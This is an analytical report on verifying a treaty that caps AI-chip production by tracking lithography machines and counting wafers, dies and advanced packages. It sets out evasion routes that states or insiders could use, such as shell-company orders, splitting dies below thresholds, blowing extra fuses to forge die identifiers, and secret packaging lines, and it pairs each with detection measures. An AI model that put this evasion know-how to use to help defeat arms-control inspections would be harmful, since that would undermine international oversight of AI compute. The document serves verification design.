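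Inspectors could limit the risk of secret production by tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend this, especially if the threshold falls. The check is strongest for EUV machines, because ASML is their only maker and can report where it delivered each one. If every EUV machine is in a declared fab, a secret plant can't use the process that TSMC uses for its leading chips.

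The previous generation of lithography machines is weaker evidence that a fab makes advanced chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report that ASML's NXT:1980, which China can still import, can make 7 nm-class logic, and probably something more advanced if a government is willing to pay for low output and poor yields. But fabs also use these machines to make much older chips, so finding one doesn't show which kind a fab makes. The number of finished wafers per machine also varies, because an older machine may need several exposures to print a pattern that EUV prints in one, which reduces its output.

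A register of new sales would also start too late. Chinese companies placed rush orders for years' worth of equipment before export controls took effect, and some restricted machines can reach China through third countries, according to the same SemiAnalysis team. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. Inspectors would have to begin with an inventory of installed and stored machines, and the register would need to include Chinese suppliers. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, describes a near-frenzied expansion of Chinese production capacity. If the chip gap does close first, a count of the most advanced machines will become a poorer guide to who can make competitive chips.

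Equipment other than lithography machines is also worth tracking. SMIC's idle equipment shows that a production line can't start until all its essential machines are in place, so inspectors could choose whichever has the fewest makers and fewest other uses.

### AI wafers inside a declared fab

A fab could also make undeclared AI wafers in a building that inspectors visit every week. Keeping them out of the records would be hard, because making them uses blank wafers and machine time, and they then have to leave the building. Recording them as something else would be easier.

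TSMC's experience with Huawei shows how this can happen even when the fab isn't part of the scheme. According to the 2025 report by Patel and colleagues, Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, and has used shell companies to get access. Assuming a die of about 665 mm² and a 70% yield, those orders would have taken around 55,000 wafers. Nobody had to hide a fab or a wafer, and TSMC's production records could have been accurate except for the identity of the final customer.

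Random checks of wafers might have caught this, though a wafer count alone would not have. Suppose 38,000 AI wafers were hidden among the roughly 3.4 million a year that fabs declared for other uses. An inspector who examined 270 wafers at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden wafer. If only 2,100 were hidden, the inspector would need to examine about 4,900 for the same chance. Even if the inspector destroyed all 4,900 wafers, they would cost less than $100 million, compared with TSMC's 2025 revenue of about $63.5 billion from the same nodes.

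The calculation assumes that inspectors, not the fab, choose the wafers, and that they can recognise an AI die. The cameras and the balance of starts and completions support the first assumption, because a wafer the fab kept out of the sample would leave a gap in the balance. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a designer who knew about the inspections could make an AI die look less typical, even if large networking chips and server processors may now look different from an Nvidia die.

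### Older processes and the meaning of "leading-edge"

Epoch AI counted 3 nm and 5 nm wafers because the leading American designers use those nodes. A treaty that did the same would have missed the 7 nm Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei, and it would also miss SMIC's current production. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors more densely than its predecessors but still belongs to the 7 nm class and remains well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. The United States would be unlikely to accept a 5 nm cut-off, because SMIC could then expand without limit and China might have no fabs under inspection.

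A chipmaker can compensate for an older process by using more silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for the older process. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) earlier relayed a report that SMIC's 7 nm capacity would double in 2026. These chips use more power for the same work, but a government that wants them for strategic reasons may accept the higher power use.

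The cut-off therefore has to be at 7 nm or older, which makes the count much larger. TSMC (2026) classes 7 nm as advanced technology and reports that it provided 10% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $4 billion. At $16,000 each, the lowest price that Epoch AI considers for a 5 nm wafer, that revenue represents about 250,000 wafers in three months. The true number is probably higher, because wafers from older nodes usually cost less. Moving the cut-off from 5 nm to 7 nm would add at least a million TSMC wafers a year, and about 700,000 more from SMIC if it reaches 60,000 a month. One per cent of the total would then be more wafers, although each missing 7 nm wafer would represent less computing power.

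The US foundry rule covers chips made at 16/14 nm and below. For a treaty, full counting at 7 nm and below would probably be enough for now, with lighter reporting between 7 and 16 nm to show whether anyone was moving AI production to older lines. The treaty should define these thresholds by measured transistor density instead of node names, because names like "7 nm" no longer describe the size of any particular part of the chip, and a fab can rename a process without changing it.

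## Counting logic dies

A count of logic dies can leave out the roughly nine in ten leading-edge wafers that don't go into AI chips. Inspectors can also track a die for the life of its chip, which they can't do with a wafer because it is cut up during production. But a treaty that counts dies has to define which ones qualify, and every simple rule has exceptions.

### What wafer testing records

Before the wafer is cut, a machine called a wafer prober makes electrical contact with each die, runs test patterns through it and accepts or rejects it. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022), software then maps the good and bad dies. Files in a standard industry format record how many dies passed on each wafer and which quality grade, or bin, they went into, and log every change made to the files. Al Shaikh and colleagues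 suggest using these files to detect falsified yields, secret overproduction and the shipment of rejected dies.

For an inspector, the test results should balance:

die positions on tested wafers = fully working dies + partly working dies + rejected dies

The design fixes the number of die positions on each wafer, so 1,000 wafers with 62 positions each must produce 62,000 entries. A fab that left out some dies would leave gaps in the map, but it could still lie about a die's condition.

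The tester can also give each die a permanent identifier by blowing one-time fuses in the silicon. According to IEEE-USA InSight, this electronic chip ID records where the die was made, its wafer number and its position on the wafer. Designers can add a speed grade, and the tools for reading the ID cost less than $250. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit ID containing the lot, wafer and coordinates, which the company programs during the first test of the device.

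Not every chip has a unique identifier. The relevant standard, IEEE (2013), describes its instruction for reading the identifier as "new, optional", so a chip can conform without it. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls such identifiers far from universal, though better established in processors and other complex chips. A treaty would have to make them compulsory, as the hypothetical agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* does for every cutting-edge AI chip.

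Testing doesn't always happen at the fab. TVBS News reports that KYEC, a Taiwanese testing company, probes wafers for AI processors, and DIGITIMES reports that TSMC sent more of this work to its affiliate Xintec in 2025. KYEC has since opened a plant in Singapore that can also probe wafers (KYEC 2026). Inspectors would therefore need to match the wafers leaving a fab with those arriving at a testing site, possibly in another country.

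### A record that nobody can secretly rewrite

Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has a list of every AI die it has made. Cankaya infers this from how fabs track yields and defects, and TSMC has not confirmed it. Cankaya proposes that TSMC commit to the list cryptographically, so that nobody can change it later without being caught.

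The method relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Changing one character gives a completely different string, and finding other data that produces the same string is practically impossible. TSMC would hash the record of each die, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single "root" hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. TSMC would publish the root each time it added a batch of dies, but keep the individual entries and the batch size secret.

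If an employee later deleted a die from the list or changed its wafer number, the recalculated root would no longer match the published one. TSMC could also prove that a particular die was on the list without revealing the others. With a million dies in a batch, the proof would need about 20 hashes. Outsiders could guess the pattern that die identifiers follow, so TSMC should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. The technique is well tested, since web browsers already use it to check a public log of billions of website security certificates.

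The threat is real enough to justify such a cheap measure. Xu, Rahman and colleagues warn in *Electronics Supply Chain Integrity Enabled by Blockchain* (2019) that a malicious insider can alter a central list of chip identifiers without anyone noticing. Cankaya points out that Taiwanese authorities detained current and former TSMC employees in 2025 on suspicion of stealing process secrets. Someone with such access might also be able to edit production records.

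Timing matters because a hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since TSMC published the hash. If somebody altered the 2023 records before the first commitment, the hash would match the altered version. Cankaya wants TSMC to start soon partly because a record committed before a political dispute will be more believable during one.

Keeping the entries secret also protects TSMC's business, because a public list of identifiers could reveal yields, as Xu and colleagues note. But inspectors can't count dies from a root hash, so they would have to see the entries, at least for AI designs. Cankaya suggests disclosing them to people with clearance when necessary.

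Someone could also tamper with the identifier in the chip. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) calls this kind of identifier susceptible to tampering, while Cankaya considers large-scale tampering very hard. The disagreement is partly about what the attacker wants. A blown fuse can't be restored, so writing an arbitrary new identifier means opening the package and reworking the circuit with an ion beam, which is implausible for thousands of chips. Blowing extra fuses is easier. If the die's column on the wafer is stored as an ordinary binary number, one more blown fuse could turn column 4 (100) into column 5 (101), giving the die its neighbour's identity. Storing every bit next to its opposite would expose this, because an extra blown fuse would make the two bits in a pair match. A treaty could then treat any chip with an invalid identifier as a violation.

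### What the record can't show

A production record doesn't show where a chip went. The TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei would have appeared in it as production for an ordinary customer. According to the think tank CNAS (2024), setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, but exposing one can take investigators years.

Tracking a die also requires every later holder to record when it changes hands. In Xu and colleagues' proposed system, the designer registers each chip in a shared ledger, the seller releases ownership, and the buyer checks the chip and claims it. If a second chip appears with the identifier of one already sold to an end user, the system flags it as counterfeit. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) applies the same idea to chiplets, the smaller dies that work together in one package. The industry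 also has a standard for linking the records, SEMI E142. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that it can be used to trace how a product was assembled, from the wafer through a multi-die package to the circuit board.

Dies are also changing hands more often. In August 2026, TSMC began outsourcing the first stage of its CoWoS packaging, which attaches dies to the interposer, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers*.

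The record could also be incomplete from the start. Cankaya considers this scenario contrived, because a government would have had to arrange secret production before it had much reason to. This argument is persuasive for chips made up to now but less so for future chips, because a treaty would give governments a reason to produce them secretly. Inspectors would have to check the number of entries against an independent wafer count.

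Finally, the proposal covers only TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC than its predecessor did, and even a perfect record in Taiwan would not cover dies made in China. Xu and colleagues' ledger has the same limit, since it can be used to verify only chips from participating companies.

A reliable total would still be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of AI chips as a separate verification goal. Inspectors can't do that by subtraction unless they know how many chips exist, and at present they would have only an outside estimate of about 20 million.

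### Which dies should count?

Somebody writing the rule could define an AI die by its area, its number of transistors, its peak performance or its design.

Area is the easiest to check, because an inspector can measure it on the wafer. But the number of transistors that fit in a given area varies widely between manufacturing processes, and a transistor threshold corrects for this. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P process fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre and SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million. A die with 30 billion transistors, the number at which US rules start to presume that a package is a restricted AI chip, would therefore measure about 134 mm² on N3P and 265 mm² on N+3.

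Peak performance is closest to what a treaty would be meant to limit. But it depends on the clock speed and power supply of the finished chip, so an inspector looking at a wafer would have to trust the designer's specifications.

Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be easy to recognise by their HBM and matrix circuits, but according to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, this describes current designs, which are expected to change. AI chips are easy to tell apart from an ordinary phone chip such as Huawei's Kirin 9020, whose 137 mm² die is about a sixth of the area of each die in Nvidia's B300. Other products are harder to distinguish from AI chips.

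Graphics cards are the hardest case. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, the same figure Huawei gives for the Ascend 950. Both therefore have a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. Nvidia's card has matrix circuits and no HBM, and Huawei's 950PR probably has no HBM either. Nvidia also uses the card's die design, GB202, in its RTX 5090 gaming card. Any performance threshold low enough to include Huawei's flagship would also include a card that people buy for video games.

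Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and call for further research into whether such chips could be used for violations. Scher and colleagues are more worried, and warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the computation needed to train an AI to a given level kept falling threefold each year. After two years, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would have to drop below two to give the same protection, and four of these graphics cards would exceed that lower limit. They also doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

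Server processors are also becoming harder to distinguish from AI chips, since some now include matrix circuits. Large networking dies, by contrast, do little of the arithmetic that AI needs, but they can match an AI die in size and transistor count.

Even phone chips may not stay below the 30 billion transistor line. In 2026 Huawei began stacking part of its phone chips' logic in two layers, which it says raises their density to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. A chip with that density and the footprint of the Kirin 9020 would have nearly 33 billion transistors.

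The table applies three thresholds to single dies. The limits for area and TPP are only illustrative.

| Die | Over 500 mm² | Over 30 billion transistors | TPP over 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Huawei Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| Nvidia GB202, used in gaming cards | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Large networking die | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
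| Two-layer Huawei phone chip, 137 mm² footprint | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Ascend 950 die split into four, 100 mm² each | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The most serious problem, shown in the last row, is that no threshold for single dies will catch a design split into chiplets unless it is low enough to catch phone chips too. The US rule therefore counts the transistors in the whole package, but the package doesn't exist yet when the wafer is tested.

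A list of designs would avoid some of this. Owners would register every design above a low size limit, perhaps 50 mm² on an advanced process, for review and declare which packages it could be part of. Reviewers would then decide whether it was an AI die and how much computing power to assign to it. There are far fewer designs than dies, and inspectors could link each design to its photomasks, which carry barcodes and identification numbers and can cost millions of dollars. Al Shaikh and colleagues note that a separate mask shop, typically outside the fab, makes the photomasks. Inspectors could therefore check the register outside the fab.

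The drawbacks are that reviewers would see valuable trade secrets and parties would argue over dies like GB202. The parties could compromise by counting such a die only when it goes into a workstation or server card, but buyers could still put gaming cards in a data centre.

### Why Huawei's smaller dies defeat a size threshold

A treaty that counted dies over 500 mm² would have included Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, which has two dies of about 665 mm² each, but missed the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 mm² each.

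Omitting the Ascend 950 would leave out about 61% of the AI computing power Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s that year, out of 1.5 million AI chips in all. At roughly half an H100 each, they would provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents.

Huawei probably made the change to improve yield. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. If defects are spread evenly, that implies a yield of roughly 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² die.

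| | 665 mm² dies | 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

The 0.8 comes from Epoch AI's totals for 2026, and the calculation ignores packaging losses and any use of partly working dies. Real yields could be quite different. But on these assumptions, smaller dies more than double the computing power from each wafer, so a designer gains from going below the threshold even if nobody enforces it.

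This also makes evasion hard to prove. If Huawei had made the same change under a treaty, other governments might have accused it of cheating, and Huawei could have cited better yields as its reason. Lowering the threshold to 350 mm² would only encourage even smaller dies, perhaps four of 200 mm², with a yield of nearly 60% on the same assumptions. But Huawei would then have to join more dies in each package, with more chances for the packaging to fail.

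### Partly working dies and scrap

AI dies contain many copies of the same processing block, so a designer can switch off faulty blocks and still sell the die. The number of "good" dies therefore depends partly on which products the company chooses to sell. Suppose a die has 100 blocks and the main product needs 90 of them to work. Of 1,000 dies, 500 meet that standard and another 200 have between 60 and 89 working blocks. The yield is 50% if the company sells only the main product, but 70% if it also sells a cheaper version that needs 60 blocks, so the count of good dies from the same wafers rises by 40%.

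If a treaty assigned each die the performance recorded at the test, the fab would have a reason to record dies as worse than they are. Software might also be able to switch some blocks back on later. It would be safer to count every usable die at its design's full performance unless the faulty blocks had been permanently disconnected. This would overstate the output of a fab with poor yields, which for now would mostly affect China.

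Inspectors can check for good dies hidden among the rejects by retesting a random sample. A fab that makes 1 million good dies at a 70% yield rejects about 429,000. If it hid another 10,000 good dies among them, an inspector who retested 130 at random before the rejects were destroyed would have a 95% chance of finding at least one good die. The sample is small, but retesting requires a tester that the fab doesn't control and the test program for the design, which the design's owner may not want to share.

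Some dies are lost later because cutting can damage them. Hurtarte (2025) lists separate tests for AI accelerators on the wafer, after cutting, after the dies are attached to the interposer, and on the finished package. Inspectors could update the count after each test.

### When one die sits on top of another

Stacked logic makes it unclear what counts as one die. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to arrive in 2028 with at least two layers of logic. Huawei's version of stacking, LogicFolding, should reach its AI chips in 2030, after several generations of phone chips. If a treaty measured only a chip's footprint or counted each stack as a single die, a manufacturer could double the logic in its chips without using more of its quota.

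One fix is to count each layer of logic separately, but how easy that is depends on how the layers are joined. In die-to-wafer bonding, a machine places dies that have passed their tests onto another wafer, so inspectors can count them first. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, two whole wafers are joined before cutting, and a good die may land on a bad one. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work, only 49% of the stacks will have two good layers. Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mainly on wafer-to-wafer bonding. The factory would therefore have to test both wafers before bonding and the stacks afterwards, and inspectors would need both sets of results.

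The layers may also come from different production lines. AMD's MI450X already places a 2 nm die on a 3 nm base. Nvidia is developing custom base dies for its memory stacks. These dies take over some memory-control work from the main processor, so a definition of "logic die" could end up including part of the memory. Counting by TPP would avoid this, since those base dies don't do the main calculations.

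It may be possible to read the identifiers inside a stack. A 2019 standard, IEEE 1838, defines how testers can reach the individual dies. eeNews Automotive's *1838-2019 test standard for 3D chips adds parallel operation* names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as a potential user of the standard.

### How dies compare with wafers

Counting dies involves the same fabs as counting wafers, so it doesn't reduce the number of governments that must agree. It also involves the test houses, and the packaging companies if inspectors follow the dies further.

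Dies are much easier to hide than a fab. One percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is 59,000 chips. If these were all B300s, their 118,000 logic dies would take up less than 80 litres without packing material, about the volume of a large suitcase. Anyone who stole them would still need HBM and a packaging plant, but China has experienced packaging companies, and the dies can be stored in the meantime.

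Every AI chip needs logic dies, so there is no substitute for them like the one Huawei found for HBM. To evade the count, a chipmaker has to change the die until it no longer fits the definition of an AI die. A register of designs makes this harder, but it relies on reviewers who can recognise a disguised AI die.

A count limited to AI designs also tracks computing power far better than a wafer count, as long as it gives each design its own weight. A B300 die provides about 1.25 H100-equivalents and an Ascend 950 die about 0.25, so a quota that counted them equally would be off by a factor of five. Public figures may count either dies or packages. Nvidia announced its Rubin server rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

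The biggest advantage of dies over wafers is that they can be checked after production. According to Cankaya, inspectors can read a die's identifier through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. If they found an AI chip in an undeclared data centre, they could trace it to a position on a particular wafer and question its last recorded owner. Data centre owners have their own reasons to want such checks. Presenters from Google and Microsoft said in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone.

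## Counting advanced packages

A finished package is the first product in the supply chain that can run an AI model. Inspectors who count packages don't have to estimate die yields or separate AI wafers from phone wafers. But a packaging line is easier to build in secret than a fab, and chip designers have more and more ways to join dies.

### From interposer to finished package

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, the order in which the parts are assembled. The plant starts with a wafer of interposers. In the older version, CoWoS-S, an interposer is a piece of silicon with fine wiring on top and copper-filled holes through to its underside. CoWoS-L, which Blackwell chips use, instead has a resin-based layer with small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need the densest connections.

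In the chip-on-wafer stage, a machine places tested logic dies and memory stacks on each interposer and solders them through thousands of tiny bumps. The plant fills the gaps with resin, grinds the wafer thin and cuts it into modules. It then solders each module to a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary server board. Finally, the plant attaches a lid and tests the finished package.

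For a production cap, inspectors should count packages that pass the final test, because a failed package adds no computing power. They also need to record how many packages the plant starts, so that they can check its books:

packages started = packages passed + packages rejected + increase in packages on the line

The last term is large. At a recent estimate of 130,000 wafers a month for TSMC, an eight-week process keeps about 240,000 wafers on the line, carrying 2 to 4 million packages, depending on package size.

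Different companies may also start and finish the same package, since TSMC now sends some of the chip-on-wafer work to outside firms. Inspectors would therefore have to track each package by the identifiers of its logic dies. Otherwise they could lose track of a half-finished wafer between plants, or count it twice.

Small counting errors matter much less at the packaging step than at the fab. If inspectors had missed 1% of the packages that Nvidia sold in 2025, they would have missed about 45,000 chips. A 1% error in the wafer count could have left roughly 800,000 chips uncounted.

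The volume is manageable too. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, or about 71,000 a day worldwide. A machine could read each accelerator's serial number as it leaves the test line, and inspectors could X-ray a random sample to confirm how many dies and memory stacks each one contains.

### What analysts estimate instead

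Outsiders can't see finished packages leaving a plant, so they mostly estimate capacity, the number of packaging wafers the plant could process in a month. TSMC doesn't publish this figure or report its packaging spending separately. It assigned 10% to 20% of a $60–64 billion capital budget to packaging, testing, mask making and other items together (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). When an analyst on the call asked for the packaging figure alone, chief executive C.C. Wei declined to give it, saying that TSMC moves money to whichever step is short of machines.

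Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its capacity figures from trade reports. Later reports give much higher figures for the end of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for TSMC, plus 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at outside packagers. The bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 wafers a month to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

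Forecasts for later years are less reliable. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes its forecast to market chatter. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes Taiwanese trade reporting, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
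| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, older estimate | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026, newer estimate | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027, forecast | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028, reported plan | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The newer estimates of 120,000 to 140,000 are 36% to 59% higher. They still differ by 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. At 16 packages a wafer, that is 3.8 million chips, more than twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

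TSMC's published growth rate fits these estimates. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or at least 19-fold in total. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, it must have been below about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023.

Year-end capacity overstates the year's output when capacity is growing this fast. Multiplying the year-end figure of 70,000 wafers a month by 12 gives 840,000 for 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate is about 645,000 because it assumes capacity rose steadily through the year. Some of that capacity may also have gone unused. The four big US designers used nearly all of it in early 2025, when packaging was scarce, but only 83% to 86% in each later quarter. The rest could have gone to other customers or sat unused, or the estimate could be wrong.

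Estimates of CoWoS wafer use agree more closely for some companies than for others. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google's chips in 2025, Epoch AI's figure is 81,000 and JP Morgan's is 96,000, although JP Morgan's covers everything that Google's partner Broadcom ordered. Analysts may also be relying on the same few supply-chain reports, which would make close agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate.

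### Why more wafers may not mean more chips

Packages are growing, so each wafer holds fewer of them. Packagers measure size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in a single step, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, and is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm², on current machines. TSMC (2026) is producing packages of 5.5 reticles and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about 10 large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. Its earlier roadmaps stopped at 9.5 reticles.

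Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer from a hypothetical layout of the dies and memory stacks. For a chip like the B300, the layout has two dies of the maximum size, each 33 mm wide and 26 mm high, one above the other, with a column of four memory stacks, each 11 mm square, on either side. This block is 55 mm wide and 52 mm high. Adding 2 mm to the width and height for gaps gives an interposer of 57 × 54 mm, or 3.6 reticles. If the plant can't use the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer, a regular grid has room for 16 of these interposers.

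The table compares this with TSMC's larger sizes, on the assumption that those interposers are square.

| Interposer | Dimensions | Packages per wafer | Share of the wafer's area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the B300's, 3.6 reticles | 57 × 54 mm | 16 | 70% |
| 5.5 reticles | 69 × 69 mm | 9 | 60% |
| 14 reticles | 110 × 110 mm | 2 | 34% |

The 14-reticle package has about four times the area of the B300's package, but only an eighth as many fit on a wafer, because large squares leave much of the circle empty. A wafer holds two of them, or at most three if the plant staggers them.

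Suppose TSMC raised its capacity from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 and moved the entire line from B300-sized packages to 5.5-reticle ones. Capacity would rise by 86%, but monthly output would rise by only 4%, from 1.12 million packages to 1.17 million. Computing power would probably rise by more than 4%, because each package could hold more silicon. But the largest packages also fit less silicon on each packaging wafer, since a wafer holds either two 14-reticle packages with about 20 compute dies in total or 16 B300s with 32.

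Yield adds less uncertainty than package size does. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives a yield of 98% for the 5.5-reticle version. To estimate output from capacity, an analyst mainly needs the mix of package sizes on the line, which TSMC does not disclose. An inspector counting finished packages as they leave the line would not need that information.

But package size would matter for a quota, because one package might hold ten compute dies and another only two. As with dies, the quota would need to weight each design by its computing power.

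### Who else can package AI chips

DIGITIMES expects 85.8% of the high-end accelerators shipped in 2027 to use TSMC's packaging, which would leave about 3.7 million chips for other packaging companies.

TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity is driving work to its competitors. Wei told investors in July 2026 that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang 2026) describes independent packaging companies, known as OSATs, expanding at the same time. The largest are ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. AsiaAI.FYI also lists UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, as a supplier to Nvidia and the big cloud companies.

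Some of this new capacity won't go into AI accelerators. TSMC serves accelerator customers first, so makers of server processors are taking their orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD will also use more of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 because of demand for processors to run AI agents. A treaty could exclude these processors by counting only packages with HBM, but that would also exclude Huawei's Ascend 950PR. A register of designs would better separate accelerators from server processors.

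Intel's alternative, EMIB-T, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies. A treaty that counted interposer wafers instead of finished packages would therefore miss it. Focus Taiwan reported yields of about 90% in May 2026. Wei welcomed the competition, because every package that Intel assembles lets TSMC sell more logic wafers. If TSMC has little reason to defend its position, its share of packaging will probably keep falling.

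TSMC still leads in the largest packages. In October 2026, Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages and that he believed nobody else could (张, *台积电法说会*). He has an interest in saying so, and even if he is right, the lead doesn't cover B300-sized packages. Samsung has a similar interposer technology, I-Cube, and used it for the Kunlun AI chip from the Chinese company Baidu, but it is unclear how much AI packaging Samsung does now.

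Chinese packagers matter most for a treaty. JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor all offer ways of joining dies at high density. US export controls keep Huawei from using TSMC, so plants in China presumably package the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. If each chip needed an interposer 45 mm square, a wafer would hold 24 interposers, and the year's output would take about 5,200 wafers a month, only 4% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Huawei may need fewer, because its 950PR probably has no HBM and may not need an interposer.

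Panel-based packaging would make "wafers per month" obsolete. TSMC's version, CoPoS, replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space. A 310 mm square panel, for example, would hold 16 of the 5.5-reticle packages instead of the 9 that fit on a wafer, and 4 of the 14-reticle packages instead of 2. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans pilot production for mid-2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029, and that Nvidia's Feynman chips will probably be the first to use CoPoS.

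Other designs don't use advanced packaging. Cerebras, an American company, sells a processor made from a single piece of silicon of about 46,000 mm², nearly as large as a wafer allows. Its memory is on the same silicon, so it has no HBM and no separate dies to join. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, the workstation card with half the TPP of an H100, has one logic die and ordinary memory chips on a circuit board.

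| Method | Status in late 2026 | Treatment in a count of finished packages |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-like lines at ASE, SPIL and Amkor | In production and expanding | Included, but server processors need separating |
| Intel's EMIB-T | Yield of about 90% reported, volume unclear | Included if the definition doesn't require an interposer |
| TSMC's CoPoS panels | Pilot production planned for mid-2027 | Included |
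| TSMC's SoW-X, a 40-reticle package | Planned for 2029 | Included, with one package per wafer and a very large weight |
| Cerebras's wafer-sized processor | On sale | Missed unless the treaty names it |
| Graphics cards without HBM | In volume production | Missed |

So the treaty should define a package by its contents rather than by how the plant joined the parts. Even then, inspectors would need the fab's records to find processors like Cerebras's. Each one takes up an entire leading-edge wafer, so it is one of the easier AI products to spot in those records.

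### Hiding a packaging line

A secret packaging line could be small. At a 90% yield, making 100,000 chips like the B300 a year requires just under 7,000 packaging wafers, or fewer than 600 a month.

A packaging line would also be much cheaper than a fab. In 2026, TSMC plans to spend $6 billion to $12.8 billion on packaging, testing and masks together, and between 3.5 and 8 times as much on advanced chipmaking processes. It is adding capacity to package roughly 60,000 more wafers a month that year, which works out to $100,000 to $210,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. At that rate, a line for 600 wafers a month might cost $60 million to $130 million. This estimate is crude, because the budget covers more than packaging, some of the machines are for 2027, and a newcomer would pay more than TSMC. But a government willing to violate a treaty could afford several times as much.

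Equipment is less of an obstacle for a packaging plant than for a fab. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the transistors on a 5 nm die, so a packager can use older lithography equipment, which is common, instead of EUV machines. It also doesn't need a new building that would show up in satellite images. In 2024, for example, TSMC bought a former display factory in Tainan to turn it into a packaging plant.

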